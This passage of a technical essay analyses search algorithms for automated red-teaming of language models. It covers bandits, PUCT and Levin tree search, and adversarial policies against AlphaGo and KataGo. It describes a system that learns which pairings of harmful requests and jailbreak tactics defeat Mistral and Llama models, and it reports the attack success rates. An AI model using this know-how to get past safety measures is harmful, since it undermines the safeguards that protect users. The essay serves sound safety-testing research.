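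Thompson sampling can still explore well when its prior gives the exact truth a minute probability. Liu and Li point out that a uniform prior over many independent options does this and still comes with strong guarantees, because each test of an option bears on a great many models at once. The problem arises with strongly informative priors. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), which uses a learned sequence model as the prior, makes the same distinction. Standard guarantees assume diffuse priors, which ensure that every option gets enough tests. The guarantee for the learned prior includes a per-test penalty for the model's errors, which does not shrink as the run gets longer.

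### When the options cannot be listed

UCB1 begins by trying every option once, which takes ten tests if the options are ten attack styles. If the options are individual prompts, this step is infeasible, because even the two-token proposer from earlier could generate 1.3 × 10³⁰ different tests. Grouping prompts into styles makes the list short enough, but the guarantee then applies to styles rather than individual prompts, and the prompts that represent each style depend on what the proposer tends to generate.

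Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, studied what is possible when the options outnumber the tests. At each step the search can either retest an option it already has or draw a fresh one at random. Without some assumption about the fresh draws, finding a good option can be arbitrarily hard. Theirs is that the chance of drawing an option within ε of the best possible average reward is roughly

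ε^β,

where β describes how rare good options are. Their method draws a limited number of options, about *n*^(β/(1+β)) for a run of *n* tests, and then runs a variant of UCB on those alone. Regret is of the same order when β is above 1 or the best possible average reward is 1, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than this rate. To find an option within ε of the best, any search must draw about 1/ε^β of them, and it has to spend at least one test on each.

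The next table shows the effect of β in a run of 10,000 tests, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored:

| β | Chance that a fresh draw is within 0.1 of the best | Options to draw | Average loss per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 4,000 | 0.40 |

A sensible bandit rule loses almost nothing when good options are common, but no bandit rule can compensate when they are rare, because it only chooses among options already drawn and doesn't affect what is drawn next. In red-teaming, the proposer supplies the new draws, so β depends on the proposal distribution *q*, and the search still depends on the prior that the bandit seemed to have replaced.

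de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (2021), in *Bandits with many optimal arms*, make the connection even more direct. They assume that a fresh draw is one of the best options with probability *p**, and that all other options are worse by at least Δ. They show that 1/*p** then plays the part that the number of options plays in the ordinary theory. Regret must grow at least as fast as log *T* / (*p**Δ). Their analysis doesn't need the draws to be uniform, so if a language model supplies them, *p** is simply the probability that *q* gives to the best tests. For a flaw that only those tests expose, that is its failure mass.

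Their guarantee is better for finding a good option once than for collecting reward throughout. An algorithm that knows neither *p** nor Δ can make its chance of ending up with a worse option fall almost exponentially in *T*Δ²*p**. This suits a red team, which usually cares more about finding a flaw than about how many tests succeed along the way. But if *p** is one in a million and Δ is 0.5, *T* has to reach 4 million before *T*Δ²*p** equals 1, and the algorithm learns very little when *T* is well below that.

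Keeping regret low does require some knowledge of how common good options are. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, consider *K* options of which *A* are equally good and the rest worse. When *A* is small compared with *K*, the best achievable worst-case regret is about √(*KT*/*A*). Since *A*/*K* is the chance that a random option is a good one, this is √(*T*/*p*) again, though the problem and proof are different. They also prove that a search tuned nearly perfectly for *A* good options must do worse by a factor of about √(*A*/*B*) if there are only *B*. A search tuned for a target with 100 good lines of attack would have about ten times the best achievable regret on a target with only one. This could easily happen if a team tunes its tools on an old, poorly defended model and then uses them on a better-defended one.

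The theory also leads to some recommendations that a red team should ignore. Wang and colleagues found that when the pool contains many good options, a search needs to explore each one much less than UCB1 does, and can drop a good option after a few unlucky tests because it will find others. This is sensible when the goal is reward, but a tester who wants a list of distinct flaws may permanently miss one this way.

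### A red-teamer that learns what to combine

The Adaptive Instruction Composition system, by Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One, deals with the huge number of possible tests by building them from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for getting a model to comply. These were written by people and gathered from the internet for an earlier system, WildTeaming. Each instruction combines one request with one tactic, and an attacker model (Mixtral 8x7B) turns it into a test. There are about 672 million such pairs, and more than 8 trillion combinations of one request with two tactics.

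WildTeaming picks its combinations at random. In each round, the newer system scores 500 random candidates with a neural form of Thompson sampling and runs only the one with the best score. Its network has just 2,201 weights and takes as input ten numbers representing the meaning of each request and each tactic. Each score is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, with a wider spread for candidates unlike those already tested. The network is trained on the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. After a success, the system blocks that exact combination so that it can't collect reward by repeating it.

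A run of 10,000 tests can't include each of the 50,500 requests even once, so UCB1's approach is impossible here. The system instead depends on generalising from one request to others with a similar meaning. The bandit learned more slowly when the researchers used text representations that group similar meanings less well.

They compared random combination with two settings of the bandit, one that explores more and one that exploits its successes more, on three older open models. Each figure is the number of successes in 10,000 tests, with the number of different requests among them in brackets:

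| Target | Random combination | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Both bandits had more successes than random combination and succeeded on more requests. On Llama 3 70B, the exploiting bandit had five times as many successes as random combination but succeeded on only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had about a third as many successes as the exploiting one but succeeded on 53% more requests than random combination. A team that looked only at the attack success rate would pick the exploiting bandit, which covers fewer requests.

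The exploiting bandit's successful requests also became more alike. Against Mistral 7B, their average similarity rose from 0.15 among the first 500 successes to 0.33 near the end, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The exploring bandit's average stayed at about 0.15 throughout. The requests narrowed much more than the tactics did, which Zymet and colleagues take as a sign that the targets had defences against certain subjects but not against certain tactics.

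The bandits' training transferred, at least among these models. After training on Mistral 7B, the two bandits succeeded against Llama 3 70B in 18.4% and 25.4% of tests without retraining, compared with 8.8% for random combination. On HarmBench, the system succeeded against Mistral 7B on all 400 harmful behaviours and against Llama 3 70B on 93.4% of them. However, it had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour, and an attack that works 3% of the time would succeed at least once in 150 independent attempts about 99% of the time.

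The method works because successes cluster, so one success leads the network to rate similar combinations as promising. If a single odd pairing triggers a flaw and no similar pairing succeeds, the network has nothing to learn from. The pairing also has to be drawn as a candidate before it can be tried. In 10,000 rounds the system draws 5 million candidates, so any particular pair out of the 672 million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among them, regardless of how the network would rate it. Larger candidate pools of 1,000 and 1,500 did not measurably change the success rate, but finding one isolated flaw would barely affect that rate.

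The list contains only attacks that people had already tried and posted. Zymet and colleagues present this as a strength for teams that want to be sure of searching all the documented attacks, and they credit a rival system, AutoDAN-Turbo, with the ability to learn tactics from scratch that may be new. Their experiments don't cover agents, image generators or attacks hidden in documents that a target retrieves, which they leave to future work. Even for tactics on the list, Mixtral writes every test, and a classifier sends back any that it labels off-topic. If Mixtral never writes a tactic in a form that would work, the bandit will record repeated failures and learn to avoid that tactic.

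## Tree search guided by a learned policy

A bandit algorithm treats a whole test as one choice. A long conversation involves many choices, and *Monte Carlo tree search* makes them one at a time. The root of the tree is the starting position, and each branch is a possible next move, which in red-teaming could be the attacker's next message. Choosing a move at each position is its own small bandit problem.

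Game programs that build on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, guide this search with a neural network that has two outputs. The *policy* gives each move a probability of being worth trying, and the *value* estimates how good a position is. The policy lets the program search games with hundreds of legal moves per turn, because the program barely explores moves with a low probability. A red team that uses this search can therefore miss a failure that such moves lead to.

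### One simulation

The search repeats a short procedure, the simulation, hundreds or thousands of times. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) sets out the version in MuZero, a later member of the AlphaGo family:

1. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it picks a move that it has never tried.
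2. It adds the position that this move leads to as a new node of the tree.
3. The network evaluates the new position, and the program stores its value and the policy probabilities of its moves.
4. The program goes back up the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each move on it and updating each move's average value.

If a move averaged 0.2 over three visits and a fourth visit gives a value of 0.6, its average becomes (3 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.3. In a two-player game, the value changes sign at each turn because the players want opposite things. A red-teaming search doesn't need this sign change if only the attacker chooses moves.

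Everything depends on the score in the first step. UCT, the older rule, applies the UCB1 idea at every node. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, write it as

*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *n* is its number of visits, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, and *c* is a constant. UCT tries every move once before it repeats any. PUCT, the AlphaZero rule, is

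*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *P* is the move's policy probability. The bonus is now proportional to *P*, and untried moves no longer go first. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, writes that researchers generally assume PUCT came from experiment and not from a formal guarantee.

Suppose one move's value stays 0.1 below the best move's. In the first million visits to the position, UCT with UCB1's constant tries that move about 2,500 times. PUCT with *c* = 1.25 tries it about 1,200 times if its policy probability is 0.1, and 12 times if that probability is 0.001.

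### When PUCT first tries an improbable move

The wait for a first visit follows directly from the rule. Suppose that one move looks best and already has nearly all the visits. Its bonus has almost vanished, so its score is close to its value, *Q*\*. An untried move has *n* = 0, so its score is *q*₀ + *cP*√*N*, where *q*₀ is the value that the program assumes for moves it has not tried. The untried move wins once *cP*√*N* exceeds *Q*\* − *q*₀. Calling that difference the gap, the first visit comes at about

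*N* = (gap / (*cP*))².

If the move still looks as bad after *k* − 1 visits, its bonus has been divided by *k*, so the *k*-th visit comes at about *k*² times as many simulations as the first. With a gap of 0.1 and *c* = 1.25:

| Policy probability *P* | First visit | Tenth visit | Average wait if the program drew moves at random from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,400 | 640,000 | 1,000 |
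| 0.0001 | 640,000 | 64 million | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 64 million | 6.4 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

The formula leaves out the best move's own small bonus. Including it raises the first figure to about 8,300 if the policy gives that move nearly all the remaining probability, but makes little difference in the lower rows.

A search guided this way can therefore take much longer to try an improbable move than blind sampling from the same policy, because the wait grows with 1/*P*² instead of 1/*P*. PUCT is also deterministic, so an untried move can't be visited early by chance, as it could be with random draws. But if the first visit reveals a high value, the move's average rises above the others and more visits follow at once, so the *k*² rule applies only to moves whose estimated values stay low.

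The delays compound when a failure needs two improbable moves in a row, because the search tries the second move only after many visits to the position that follows the first, and it rarely visits that position. If both moves have a policy probability of 0.001 and both look 0.1 worse than the alternative, the search must visit the position after the first move 6,400 times before it tries the second. That takes 6,400² × 6,400 simulations from the root, or about 260 billion. Sampling moves at random from the policy would produce both moves once in a million attempts on average.

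Many programs increase *c* during the search, which leads them to try improbable actions sooner. MuZero sets *c* = 1.25 + ln((*N* + 19,653) / 19,652). With the same gap, this reduces the simulations needed to reach the first visit from 6,400 to about 4,700 for *P* = 0.001, and from 640,000 to about 105,000 for *P* = 0.0001.

A very large *c* does not solve this, however, because *c* multiplies *P*. As *c* grows, the values matter less and the program allocates visits in proportion to the policy, so the wait falls only to about 1/*P*. To build programs that play like people, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took a policy that imitates human chess players and set *c* high enough to keep the search near it. With 50 simulations per move, the search beat the policy alone in 94% of games at *c* = 0.5 but only 72% at *c* =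 10. They also report that the search sometimes gave no visits to the move the human had played.

A closer match to bandit theory does not solve the problem either. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) also considers a version of UCT with the policy inside the square root, where the bonus is *c*√(*P* ln *N* / (1 + *n*)). For an untried move, this bonus grows only as √(ln *N*). With the gap and constant from the table, a move with *P* = 0.0001 would first be tried after about 6 × 10²⁷ simulations. PUCT's bonus lacks UCB1's theoretical basis, but it grows faster, so PUCT reaches such moves much sooner.

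In AlphaZero-style training, neglect can also feed on itself. The program trains its policy to match the visit counts from the search, and a move with no visits gets a target of zero. Grill and colleagues point out that the search can improve the target only for moves it has tried at least once, which is a problem for moves that need a large budget to get even one visit. Typical budgets are not large. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses 300 visits per move early in training and 800 later. With a gap of 0.1 and *c* = 1.25, 800 visits leave out every move with a policy probability below about 0.3%. (Programs of this kind add random noise to the root's policy during training, partly for this reason.)

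A red team should also switch off the early stopping that game programs use to save time. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, the engine stops searching once no other move can overtake the most visited one. That makes sense for choosing a move to play, but it cancels the late simulations in which an improbable move would have had its first visit.

### The value assumed for untried moves

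The gap in the formula depends on *q*₀, which the designer chooses. Programmers call it the *first play urgency*. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, suppose the best move has a value of 0.6, and the untried move has a policy probability of 0.001. With *c* = 1.25, the choice of *q*₀ has these effects:

| Assumption about untried moves | *q*₀ | Gap | First visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lose | −1 | 1.6 | 1.6 million |
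| They draw | 0 | 0.6 | 230,000 |
| They match the average at this position, say 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6,400 |
| They match the best move so far | 0.6 | 0 | about 1,000 |

In the last row only the bonuses differ, so the untried move has to wait until the best move has had about 1/*P* visits.

Programs have used all of these, or something close to them. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cazenave, 2021) reports that AlphaGo assumed a draw and that ELF, another Go program, used the best average among the moves already tried. The 2026 chess program uses the parent position's value, reduced somewhat.

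A fixed value can also err in the other direction. If every move tried so far has a value below −0.4 and untried moves count as draws, the untried moves look better, so the program tries every legal move before it looks any deeper. PUCT tries a move with a policy probability of zero only in this situation. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes this kind of over-exploration in positions that were going badly. As an interim fix, the program's developers dropped a move for the rest of the search if it looked no better than its parent position and had a policy probability below 0.1%, but a red team would want to keep such moves. The developers later switched to treating untried moves as losses.

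Cazenave compared three assumptions in games of Go, with 400 games per comparison. Assuming the position's average worked best. Against a program that did so, a program that assumed a draw won 13% of games at 32 evaluations per move and under 2% at 256. A program that assumed the best average won 38% at 32 evaluations and 27% at 512. These results measure playing strength. A Go program needs to find one good move quickly and loses little by ignoring a rare alternative that is equally good, but a red team may be looking for that alternative.

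When a judge scores attacks from 0 to 1 and untried messages start at 0, a single half-successful attack can postpone nearly everything the policy rates as improbable. While every attack fails completely, the gap is zero, and the search takes about 1,000 simulations to try a message with *P* = 0.001. Once another attack scores 0.6, the gap is 0.6 and the search takes 230,000 simulations to try the same message.

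### When the rewards mislead

Search can fail just as badly even when the policy is neutral. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a simple tree, now known as the D-chain. At each of *D* steps, the program can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/*D*, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/*D*, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing at every step gives 1, the highest reward in the tree. With *D* = 20, the rewards for stopping fall from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.85 and so on, and none of them indicates that a higher reward lies at the end. A red team would face a similar problem if a flaw appeared only after a long, harmless build-up and the judge scored each harmless turn lower than a blunt attack.

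Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's rule. They gave both moves a policy probability of 1/2 at every step, so only the rewards mislead. The number of simulations before the program first reaches the reward of 1 is at least

2^(2^*k*), where *k* = ⌊*D* − 1 − 2 log₂(*cD*)⌋.

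The brackets mean rounding down, and *c* here is PUCT's constant multiplied by the policy probability of 1/2. For *D* = 20 and *c* = 2, 2 log₂ 40 is about 10.6, so *k* = 8 and the bound is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ simulations. An exhaustive search of a full binary tree of that depth would try about 2²⁰ paths, roughly a million, and choosing at random at each step would also find the reward about once in a million attempts.

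The huge number comes from repeated squaring. At every step, stopping looks better than continuing by at least 1/*D*, and the bonus for continuing must make up the difference. For the next position on the right path to get *n* visits, the current one therefore needs at least (*n* / (*cD*))², or (*n*/40)² in this example. The visits also at least double with each step towards the root, because the wrong move gets at least as many as the right one, so the position eight steps below the root needs at least 4,096. The position above it then needs about 10,500 visits, the next one up about 69,000, then 3 million, then 5.4 billion, and it takes four more squarings to reach the root.

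UCT does even worse because its bonus grows with the logarithm of the visits, so the required number of visits rises exponentially at each step instead of quadratically. This is compatible with the guarantee that UCT's regret eventually grows only logarithmically, because the guarantee doesn't specify how long that takes. Coquelin and Munos trace the fault to the confidence bounds. UCB1's bonus relies on an option's rewards all coming from the same distribution. In a tree, a move's rewards depend on what the program does further down, and early on it mostly makes the wrong choices there, so the average can stay far below what the move is worth.

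The two safer alternatives have worst-case bounds that are exponential in *D*, as exhaustive search does. One uses a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, and the other runs UCB directly on the complete paths.

The D-chain is an extreme case. It has only 21 endings, so a program that never repeats a path whose result it already knows would soon try them all. Orseau and Munos suggest picturing an infinite tree instead, in which every early stop leads on to further positions. This suits red-teaming fairly well, because an attacker can always rephrase a blunt attack that scored well and try it again.

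Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary games. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 50 complete games between chess grandmasters and found that 52% contained at least one position where a shallow and a deep search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. In artificial two-player games, they also found that the time UCT took to settle on the right move grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. Better value estimates help a great deal, at least against a weak opponent. When they replaced UCT's random playouts with a chess program's evaluation of each position, UCT with 100 simulations scored 85.5% against the random-playout version with 10,000. In red-teaming, the judge or a learned value model provides these estimates, so it has to recognise a promising build-up before the failure appears. The value-guided conversation search of Jao and Lampinen could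 have the same problem.

### Levin tree search

One way to avoid misleading rewards is to ignore them. *Levin tree search*, which Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced, uses only the policy. For each position it computes

*d* / π,

where *d* is the depth, counting the root as 1, and π is the probability of the whole path, found by multiplying the policy probabilities of its moves. It always expands the position with the lowest figure next. Orseau and colleagues proved that the number of positions it expands before reaching a goal is at most the value of *d*/π for the cheapest goal.

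To prove this, let *C* be the value of *d*/π at that goal. Every position expanded before it has *d*/π ≤ *C*, so *d* ≤ *C*π. The path to a position of depth *d* contains *d* positions, so adding up *d* over the ends of all the expanded paths counts every expanded position at least once. That sum is at most *C* times the total probability of those paths. Since the total probability can't exceed 1, the search expands at most *C* positions before the goal.

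On the D-chain with 20 steps and a uniform policy, the bound is 21 × 2²⁰, or about 22 million expansions, while AlphaZero's rule needs at least 10⁷⁷ simulations. For the failure that requires two moves of probability 0.001 each, the bound is 3 million expansions, while AlphaZero's rule needs about 260 billion simulations.

Dividing by π alone would not be enough, because Orseau and colleagues show that a search that always expands the most probable position can run forever without reaching a goal of positive probability. For example, a first move with probability 1/2 might lead to an endless branch where every later move has probability 1. Every position on that branch has probability 1/2, so the search keeps following it and never reaches a position with probability 1/4. Counting depth lowers a path's priority as it gets longer.

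The test of Levin tree search used 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Sampling moves from the policy solved 669 levels with one attempt per level and 881 with up to 200. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 with 6.6 million expansions, about 3.9 million of them on the two hardest levels. With a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, it solved only 88, so most of its success came from the trained policy.

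Levin tree search ignores rewards, so it can't use credit for individual correct choices. In the earlier five-choice example, where the proposer gets each choice right with probability 0.05, that credit reduced the wait to 100 tests. Without it, the bound for Levin tree search is about 19 million expansions.

Levin tree search can also be slower than plain sampling. Its bound depends on the single easiest path to a goal, whereas the number of attempts sampling needs depends on the total probability of all the paths that reach a goal, which in red-teaming is the failure mass. If half of all the paths of a given depth reach a goal, sampling needs about two attempts, while Levin tree search may have to expand every shallower position first. Language often has many paths to a goal because many wordings can trigger the same flaw. For the two-token proposer introduced at the start, with a flaw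 that depends only on the first of 100 tokens, sampling takes two tests on average. Levin tree search over single tokens would expand about 10³⁰ positions before it completed one test. It is better suited to trees in which each move is a whole message or a type of attack than to trees of individual tokens.

No search rule can fully remove the dependence on the policy. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a lower bound showing that, for any policy, some sets of problems force every algorithm to expand on the order of *d*/π positions in the worst case. When π is close to zero because the policy is wrong about one move, Orseau and colleagues recommend mixing in a second policy, such as a uniform one. An equal mixture needs at most twice the better policy's bound. In Sokoban, adding 1% uniform noise at each step cut the total from 6.6 million expansions to 5.0 million, although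 easy levels took longer. Sokoban has only four possible moves, however, and a uniform policy over all possible messages would produce almost nothing but nonsense.

### Trees whose branches are sampled

A red-teaming program can't list every possible next message the way a chess or Sokoban program can list every legal move, so it gets a few from the proposer and builds the tree from those. The guarantees apply only to that smaller tree.

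*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to reasoning problems. At each position, a language model suggests up to three next steps, sampled from its 50 most likely tokens. Pendurkar and Sharon note that sampling can leave out the best position and everything below it, so the original theorem no longer holds. Their version of the bound takes the minimum only over endings in the sampled tree, and it limits the number of expansions before the search reaches any ending, whether or not the answer is right.

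The search still helped when the model was good enough. With Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, the search solved 70.4% of a set of logic problems, while a greedier search solved 49.0%. With the 3B model from the same family, neither method solved any of the block-stacking puzzles that needed ten or twelve steps. Pendurkar and Sharon say the quality of the model's guidance limits what their method can achieve.

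Leaving an improbable message out of the tree is worse than including it with a low score. If the proposer writes a certain kind of message with probability 0.001 and the program samples three messages at each position, that kind has about a 0.3% chance of entering the tree at a given position. If it does enter, PUCT will try it after about 6,400 simulations. Otherwise, PUCT can't try it there, however many simulations it runs.

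Branching doesn't change these odds by itself. If the five-choice failure again has one choice per message, and the program samples three messages at every position, a complete tree has 3⁵ = 243 endings. On average it contains 243 × 0.05⁵ failures, or about one per 13,000 trees, the same as 243 separate conversations would. The tree needs only 363 attacker messages instead of 1,215 because its conversations share their openings. Any further gain has to come from a value estimate that scores partly correct conversations higher, so that the search concentrates on those.

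A tree search can add to a fixed set of branches by expanding the same position more than once. In *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a program that searches for mathematical proofs can return to an earlier position and sample another step. One version picks a random earlier position whenever it reaches a dead end. In red-teaming, a message of probability *P* would enter the tree within *r* samples at a position with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^*r*, the same formula as for a fixed proposer. Messages that truncation rules out have *P* = 0, so they would still never appear.

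A program that samples its branches also needs a policy probability for PUCT. Using the proposer's own probabilities, as Jao and Lampinen suggest, would penalize an improbable message twice, because it would seldom enter the tree and, if it did, would get its first visit only after thousands of simulations. The program could instead treat the three sampled messages as equally likely, giving each a policy probability of 1/3 and an early first visit. Pendurkar and Sharon advise against a similar adjustment in their own method because it makes the model's low-confidence steps look better than high-confidence steps elsewhere in the tree. That is a drawback when the aim is to solve a problem quickly, but a red team looking for improbable failures may want that effect.

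Limited budgets make this problem more serious, because every simulation that reaches a new position requires a reply from the target. Jao and Lampinen's conversation search used 96 replies for twelve turns. If PUCT spent 96 simulations on a single position, with a gap of 0.1 and *c* = 1.25, it would not try any message with a policy probability below 0.8%, even if the tree contained it.

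## Moves that game engines missed

Game programs run far larger searches than most red teams can, yet they still miss moves. The record of a missed move often shows which of the program's two estimates was wrong. In a *policy error*, the policy gives the right move so little probability that the search tries it late or never. In a *value error*, the search reaches the important position but evaluates it incorrectly, so trying the move sooner would not have helped much.

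### Two AlphaGo moves

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. In a blog post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, the only game Lee won. Google DeepMind's current *AlphaGo* page repeats both figures.

Writers often describe these figures as policy probabilities. Neither page says that they came from the policy network, but it is a plausible source, because AlphaGo first learned how people play by training on expert games.

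If so, search chose move 37 despite its very low policy probability. With the settings in the earlier first-visit table, a move with that probability would get its first visit only after 640,000 simulations, though AlphaGo's settings were different. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been very high to make up for its low probability. This inference fits how these searches choose moves, but it is not a measurement.

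AlphaGo was unprepared for Lee's move 78, and DeepMind documented a value error at this point in the game. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, wrote that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. According to NPR (2016), he added that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

The low probability of move 78 can't explain all of this. Once Lee played the move, AlphaGo's next search started from the resulting position, so the probability of reaching that position no longer mattered. AlphaGo also had three more turns, at moves 81, 83 and 85, before its estimate fell.

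Other explanations are conjecture. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread by Solomon, Kirby and other Go players, one player suggested that AlphaGo had explored move 78 so little beforehand that it had few earlier simulations to reuse. Another replied that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, and that more time probably would not have helped, since its estimate stayed high until move 87. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the problem. Secondhand accounts of Huang's explanation also mention the policy network, which may have contributed by steering the search away from the right replies to move 78.

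David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the game that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS. AlphaGo had improved by playing against versions of itself, but only an outside opponent led it into a position that it misjudged so badly.

### A defence that the program deleted

CrazyAra, the engine in *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level*, plays a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. For a time it used the pruning rule mentioned earlier, which deleted improbable moves that looked no better than the position before them. It won four of five games against Justin Tan, the 2017 world champion, with this rule. But when the program had more time to search, the rule caused a serious failure by deleting a key defence against a checkmate threat.

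Extra search time couldn't help, because the search never reconsidered a deleted move. The rule deleted a move only when both estimates were low, but the value estimate could come from a single visit. Defensive moves are especially vulnerable to mistaken deletion, because a value network that fails to detect a threat already rates the position as good and rates a move that only removes the threat no higher.

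In another position, the search only delayed an improbable move. White faced two threats of checkmate, and the right defence began with placing a knight on a certain square. The policy gave this move a probability of 0.0000269, which ranked it 53rd of 73 legal moves. The standard search did not visit it for more than 10,000 simulations, even though the developers had slightly raised the probability of every move at the root for the test. In tournament conditions on an ordinary laptop processor, CrazyAra examined only about 7,260 positions per move, so a delay this long would have had the same effect as deleting the move, except that a faster computer could have overcome it.

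The knight move's value was high at the first visit, then fell because later simulations chose the wrong follow-up moves. It recovered to about 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, only after the search had found the right answer to each of Black's replies. The failure began as a policy error, and further policy errors deeper in the tree then made the value estimate misleading. The developers got the fastest recovery by raising the probability of every checking move, including the knight move. This fix relied on their knowledge that checks are often important in crazyhouse.

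### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

These examples are single positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for a weakness that an opponent could exploit in game after game. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. In its tree search, it took KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. It could query this network without limit but had no access to its weights.

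A beginner that loses every game to a superhuman program has no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, moved on to stronger ones as it improved, and then increased how much search KataGo used. The adversary's network also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

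The first adversary used a simple trick to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against this patched version, and it found a much deeper flaw that they might have missed if they had stopped at the first success.

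The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It plays poorly otherwise and loses to human amateurs. Training it took 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. With 600 visits (simulations) per move for the adversary, it achieved these results against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
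|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search clearly helped, but the last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one game in which the estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250 and was back above 99% at move 254. It then fell, rose and fell again before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

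This is mainly a value error. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score, the safety of the stones or the best next moves, yet without any search, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, each at KataGo's last chance to win, and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. By the first-visit formula, with the same settings as before, a billion visits are enough to try any move whose policy probability is above about 2.5 in a million. The search therefore probably visited the winning first move, which makes a simple policy error unlikely, though the policy may still have neglected important moves deeper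 in the tree.

In easier positions, more search corrected most of KataGo's mistakes. Of ten positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained only against versions of KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against versions with up to 131,072 visits, and KataGo had to look further ahead to escape its traps. In games that this adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's games.

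A comment in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests why KataGo misjudged large rings whose survival was in doubt. Such rings probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network gains little from learning the more complex method needed to judge them. KataGo trained on games it played against itself, where such positions were rare, and more than 15,000 GPU-days of this training had not corrected the flaw. An opponent with a different goal found it with a fraction of that computation.

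The adversary had also found a class of failures, not just one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned to use the method without a computer, and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot available on a public server.

### What retraining fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked well against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% of a smaller set when it used 100,000.

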